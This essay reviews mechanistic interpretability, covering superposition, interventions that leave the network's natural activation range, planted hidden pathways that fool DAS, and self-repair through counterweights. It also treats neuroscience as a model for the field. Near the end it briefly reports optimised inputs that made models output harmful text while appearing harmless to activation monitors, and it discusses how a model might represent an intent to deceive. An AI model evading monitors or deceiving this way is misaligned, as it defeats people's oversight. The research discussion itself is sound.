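Philosophers developed recursive networks and mutual manipulability to describe cells, brains and other natural mechanisms. Biologists can usually point to the parts of such a mechanism, such as proteins or neurons, but can measure and change only a few of them at a time. Researchers who study neural networks, by contrast, can read and set every activation, but they don't know which combinations of activations count as the parts.

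Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because, in their view, the variables that explain a network's behaviour are generally not its neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit these variables and then look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. The uncertainty therefore lies in the alignment map, so a model class that takes the map as given omits the hardest part of the problem.

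In biology too, a full map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how the worm behaves (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

### More concepts than units

In a cell, p53 and Apaf1 are different molecules, and a biologist can remove one and leave the other. A neural network may instead represent concepts as directions in activation space, each spread over many units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more concepts than it has units.

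Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts, A, B and C. The layer's activations lie in a plane, so the network can assign each concept a vector of length one, with 120 degrees between any two. It adds the vectors of the concepts that are present, and a later layer reads each concept by measuring how far the sum extends along that concept's vector.

| Concepts present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
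|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer turns negative readings into zero, it reads a single concept perfectly. When two concepts occur together, their readings are weaker, and when all three do, the readings cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful mainly when concepts rarely occur together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in trained toy models, where a non-linear step removes small interference but also shrinks the true values.

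Larger layers have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions are typically within about one degree of a right angle, so they hardly interfere. But when vectors far outnumber the d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between them average at least about 1/d. With d = 100, some pairs must therefore be at least 5.7 degrees away from a right angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the popular but impossible claim that 100 dimensions can easily fit 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees.

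The evidence for superposition in large language models is good but indirect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that toy networks show it definitely occurs in at least some situations. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also cites the millions of features that sparse autoencoders extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions, as direct evidence. I find this less conclusive because the number of features an autoencoder finds depends partly on how many its designers allow. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the activations can also be decomposed in other ways. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

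The directions may overlap because the overlap is useful, not only because space is limited. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a fairly small set of features with human ratings and found evidence that models align related concepts, which lets those concepts share information.

Superposition is a problem for any abstraction that gives each concept its own variable. Suppose a researcher starts at zero in the two-unit layer and moves along A's arrow until A reads 1, then along B's arrow until B reads 1. A now reads 0.25. In the opposite order, A ends at 1 and B at 0.25. This violates the requirement that setting two variables give the same result in either order. A linear change of coordinates can separate any two of the three concepts but never all three, because their readings always add up to zero. A model with constraints can include this constraint,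 but the researcher must then choose which reading changes to keep the sum at zero.

Tests of constitution also become less informative. Changing the first unit of this layer alters all three readings, so the unit qualifies as a component of all three concepts under mutual manipulability. In a large network, nearly every unit could count as part of nearly every concept in its layer.

In this respect, brains resemble neural networks more than cells do. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively to a task's variables and could still decode those variables from the remaining neurons.

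### Where the probabilities come from

Molecules in a cell collide at random, so some of the probabilities in a biological model describe the cell itself, whereas those in a model of a deterministic neural network describe only the researcher's choice of inputs.

In the small network with fair inputs, h1 is on in half of the runs with S = 1. If x is instead 1 in 90 per cent of the test inputs and y is 1 in 10 per cent, the state (1, 0) has probability 0.81 and (0, 1) has probability 0.01. With the same weights, h1 is then on in 99 per cent of the runs with S = 1.

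This matters for every model class that uses such frequencies. A recursive Bayesian network would now predict that do(S = 1) almost always switches on h1, and that d is almost always 1. Those frequencies could be useful facts about the population in a study of patients, but in a test of a network they may only reflect how someone wrote the prompts. A structural causal model keeps the frequencies separate from its equations, which stay the same when the input distribution changes.

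The choice of replacement activations also adds randomness to the results. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, and the effect varied so much between replacements that they averaged over 15 of them.

### States the network never reaches

A structural causal model defines the result of setting a variable to any value. A neural network's equations also return an output for any activation, but training has shaped that output only for the activations that inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations outside this range.

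Their simplest proof uses two units whose natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the state at the far right of the disc with the second coordinate of the state at the top gives a point at distance √2 · r from the centre, which is outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units. They also measure the effect in language models and find that three methods produce activations unlike the natural ones: patching with an average difference between classes, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS).

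A patch that moves activations outside their natural range is often harmless. If the next layer does not respond to the direction in which the patched activations are unusual, the patch has the same effect as a natural state. The patch is dangerous when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output after an intervention.

The rotated network, with p = S + z and q = S − z, shows how this can mislead. We add a unit g that equals p − q − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and set the output to o = p + g. On natural inputs p − q is 0 or 2, so g is always 0 and the network behaves as before. We then test the wrong hypothesis that p holds S, with base (0, 0, 1) and source (1, 1, 0). Swapping p gives p = 2 and q = −1, so g = 1 and o = 3. The algorithm "compute S, then add z" also gives 3, but the network's output matches it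 only because the swap activated g, which is 0 on every natural input. Over all 64 pairs the wrong hypothesis would score only 44 per cent, so a broader test would expose it in this case.

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large language model well enough to count such false successes directly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The added units were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour didn't change. After an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen switched these units off to check whether the success depended on them. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" and making a verb agree with its subject.

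When DAS was trained on a model with easily detectable planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On verb agreement, where the natural signal was stronger, the figure was 0.2 to 7 per cent in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS optimises for the predicted answer, so its objective does not favour the model's usual route. In such cases, a high interchange intervention accuracy is not evidence about the natural mechanism.

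On the pronoun task, rejecting patches that looked unusual didn't work, because two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. A better test reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer. If much of the preference for the answer disappeared, the success probably depended on abnormal activity. This test worked well except when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. Versions that also compared combinations helped in some models, but none was reliable in all of them.

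Results from unmodified models are more reassuring. The decision depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range in at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard methods. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions, its remaining successes looked normal in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30 per cent of those on verb agreement looked suspicious. In models with planted pathways, however, the test caught at most 2.6 per cent of false successes that used only abnormal combinations of neurons, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those that used abnormal neurons.

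Researchers can reduce the risk by training the alignment to stay near natural states. Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy. Liu and Chen penalised abnormal activity in later layers of GPT-2. This cut the share of successes on pronouns that came through detectable planted pathways from at least 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. Such safeguards matter most when an experiment exaggerates activations, as the Llama arithmetic study did when it multiplied features by ten.

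Among the model classes, factored space models avoid the problem, but only by excluding most interventions on activations.

### When later layers make up for a removed part

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that removing part of a neural network can be a misleading way to measure that part's importance. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They also measured the total effect, which is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output.

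For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing it should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might otherwise have explained why later layers compensated.

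A simple equation can produce the same pattern. Suppose the output is 3c + r, where c is a component and r = −c is a later unit. When c = 1, the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The direct effect of c is 3, but setting c to 0 lowers the output by only 2, because r rises from −1 to 0. Unit r seems to compensate for the loss of c, although its equation stays the same.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair usually is. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). If a later component were a backup that switches on after damage, its contribution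 would stay flat and then rise. If it always opposes the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal, called a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

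This is strong evidence against a special repair mechanism in these cases, but it may not apply to others. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the line holds only within the normal range of the signal.

Later layers also oppose earlier ones even when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The pattern appears during training and is absent from GPT-2. Since GPT-2 small has backup heads, this pattern can't be the only source of compensation. Where the pattern occurs, a feature found in one layer may be gone in the next.

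Compensation for interventions varies in other architectures. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random disturbances of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found self-repair in models for tabular data, but in one of them, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically didn't recover after interventions on early layers.

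A structural causal model can represent c, r and the output exactly even when r compensates for c, but compensation makes simpler summaries, such as a single number for a component's importance, less reliable. If r were −3c, the two routes would cancel and removing c would have no effect. The output would then be independent of c despite the arrow between them, which is the standard textbook example of a faithfulness violation.

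Some safety researchers conclude more broadly that causal explanation in terms of components has limits that better tools won't remove. They argue that if a network can produce the same behaviour through different components, finding and removing the components behind a harmful behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stop. They also point to experiments by Bailey and colleagues in 2024, in which specially optimised inputs made models produce harmful text while their activations looked harmless to monitors.

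I think the argument is right about guarantees but proves less about causal explanation. The work on counterweights explains compensation in terms of components, and the weights alone partly predicted how strong each one would be. The monitoring failures are harder to answer because they involve untested inputs, and checking a causal model on ordinary prompts may provide little evidence about those. If many sets of components can produce the same behaviour, that is also a reason to look for a high-level variable they share.

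### The case for borrowing from neuroscience

Despite these differences, several researchers want interpretability to borrow more from neuroscience. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) acknowledge that brains and networks differ in major ways, but argue that both fields intervene on parts of a system to find mechanisms that input-output behaviour doesn't reveal.

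Two proposals from 2024 recommend David Marr's three levels of analysis. Zhonghao He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it might consist of gears or silicon circuits. Each of Marr's levels answers a different question about the system, whereas levels that differ in how coarse their variables are can fall within a single Marr level. For example, neurons and attention heads both belong to the implementation level.

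Under these proposals, work on one level should constrain work on the others. One of them applies this to deception. A researcher would first ask what counts as lying for an AI system, then how a model might combine a representation of the truth with an intention to deceive, and then which components do this. According to this proposal, interpretability research has concentrated on the last question and neglected the first. That criticism seems fair, since researchers can use causal abstraction to test a variable called "intends to deceive" only after someone has defined when it should be on.

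Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against treating the location of a function as an explanation of it. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but they understood those circuits better only after proposing computational steps for them to perform. In language models, researchers located layers that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers didn't reliably edit the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues also doubt that a purely bottom-up approach can work, because even choosing which parts to record depends on assumptions.

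In November 2026, Hu and colleagues turned such lessons into rules for inferring mechanisms. Under these rules, researchers should ask how much a result depends on how it was measured, and treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They should also separate four claims that are easy to confuse: that information is present, that the network uses it, that a component plays a particular role, and that the components work together in a particular way.

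Biological examples show why removing a component isn't enough to establish its role. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. Brief silencing also disrupts other circuits, so it can exaggerate the region's importance, whereas self-repair in neural networks usually makes a component look less important. A standard ablation resembles only the brief silencing, because the network's weights stay fixed afterward unless someone retrains it.

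Ablating components separately and then together can reveal redundancy in a neural network. An experiment in mice used the same approach. While a mouse prepares a movement, activity in each half of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. This showed that the halves are partly redundant and that one can restore the other.

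The last rule is to look for what stays the same when the details change, for example across networks trained from different random starting points. Hu and colleagues cite cases where the algorithm stayed fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. The rule could help choose between explanations that fit equally well, such as S = x + y and T = y + z in the original small network. If retraining sometimes produced the rotated network, S would fit both networks and T would fit only the original. That would be a reason to prefer S as an account of what training tends to produce.
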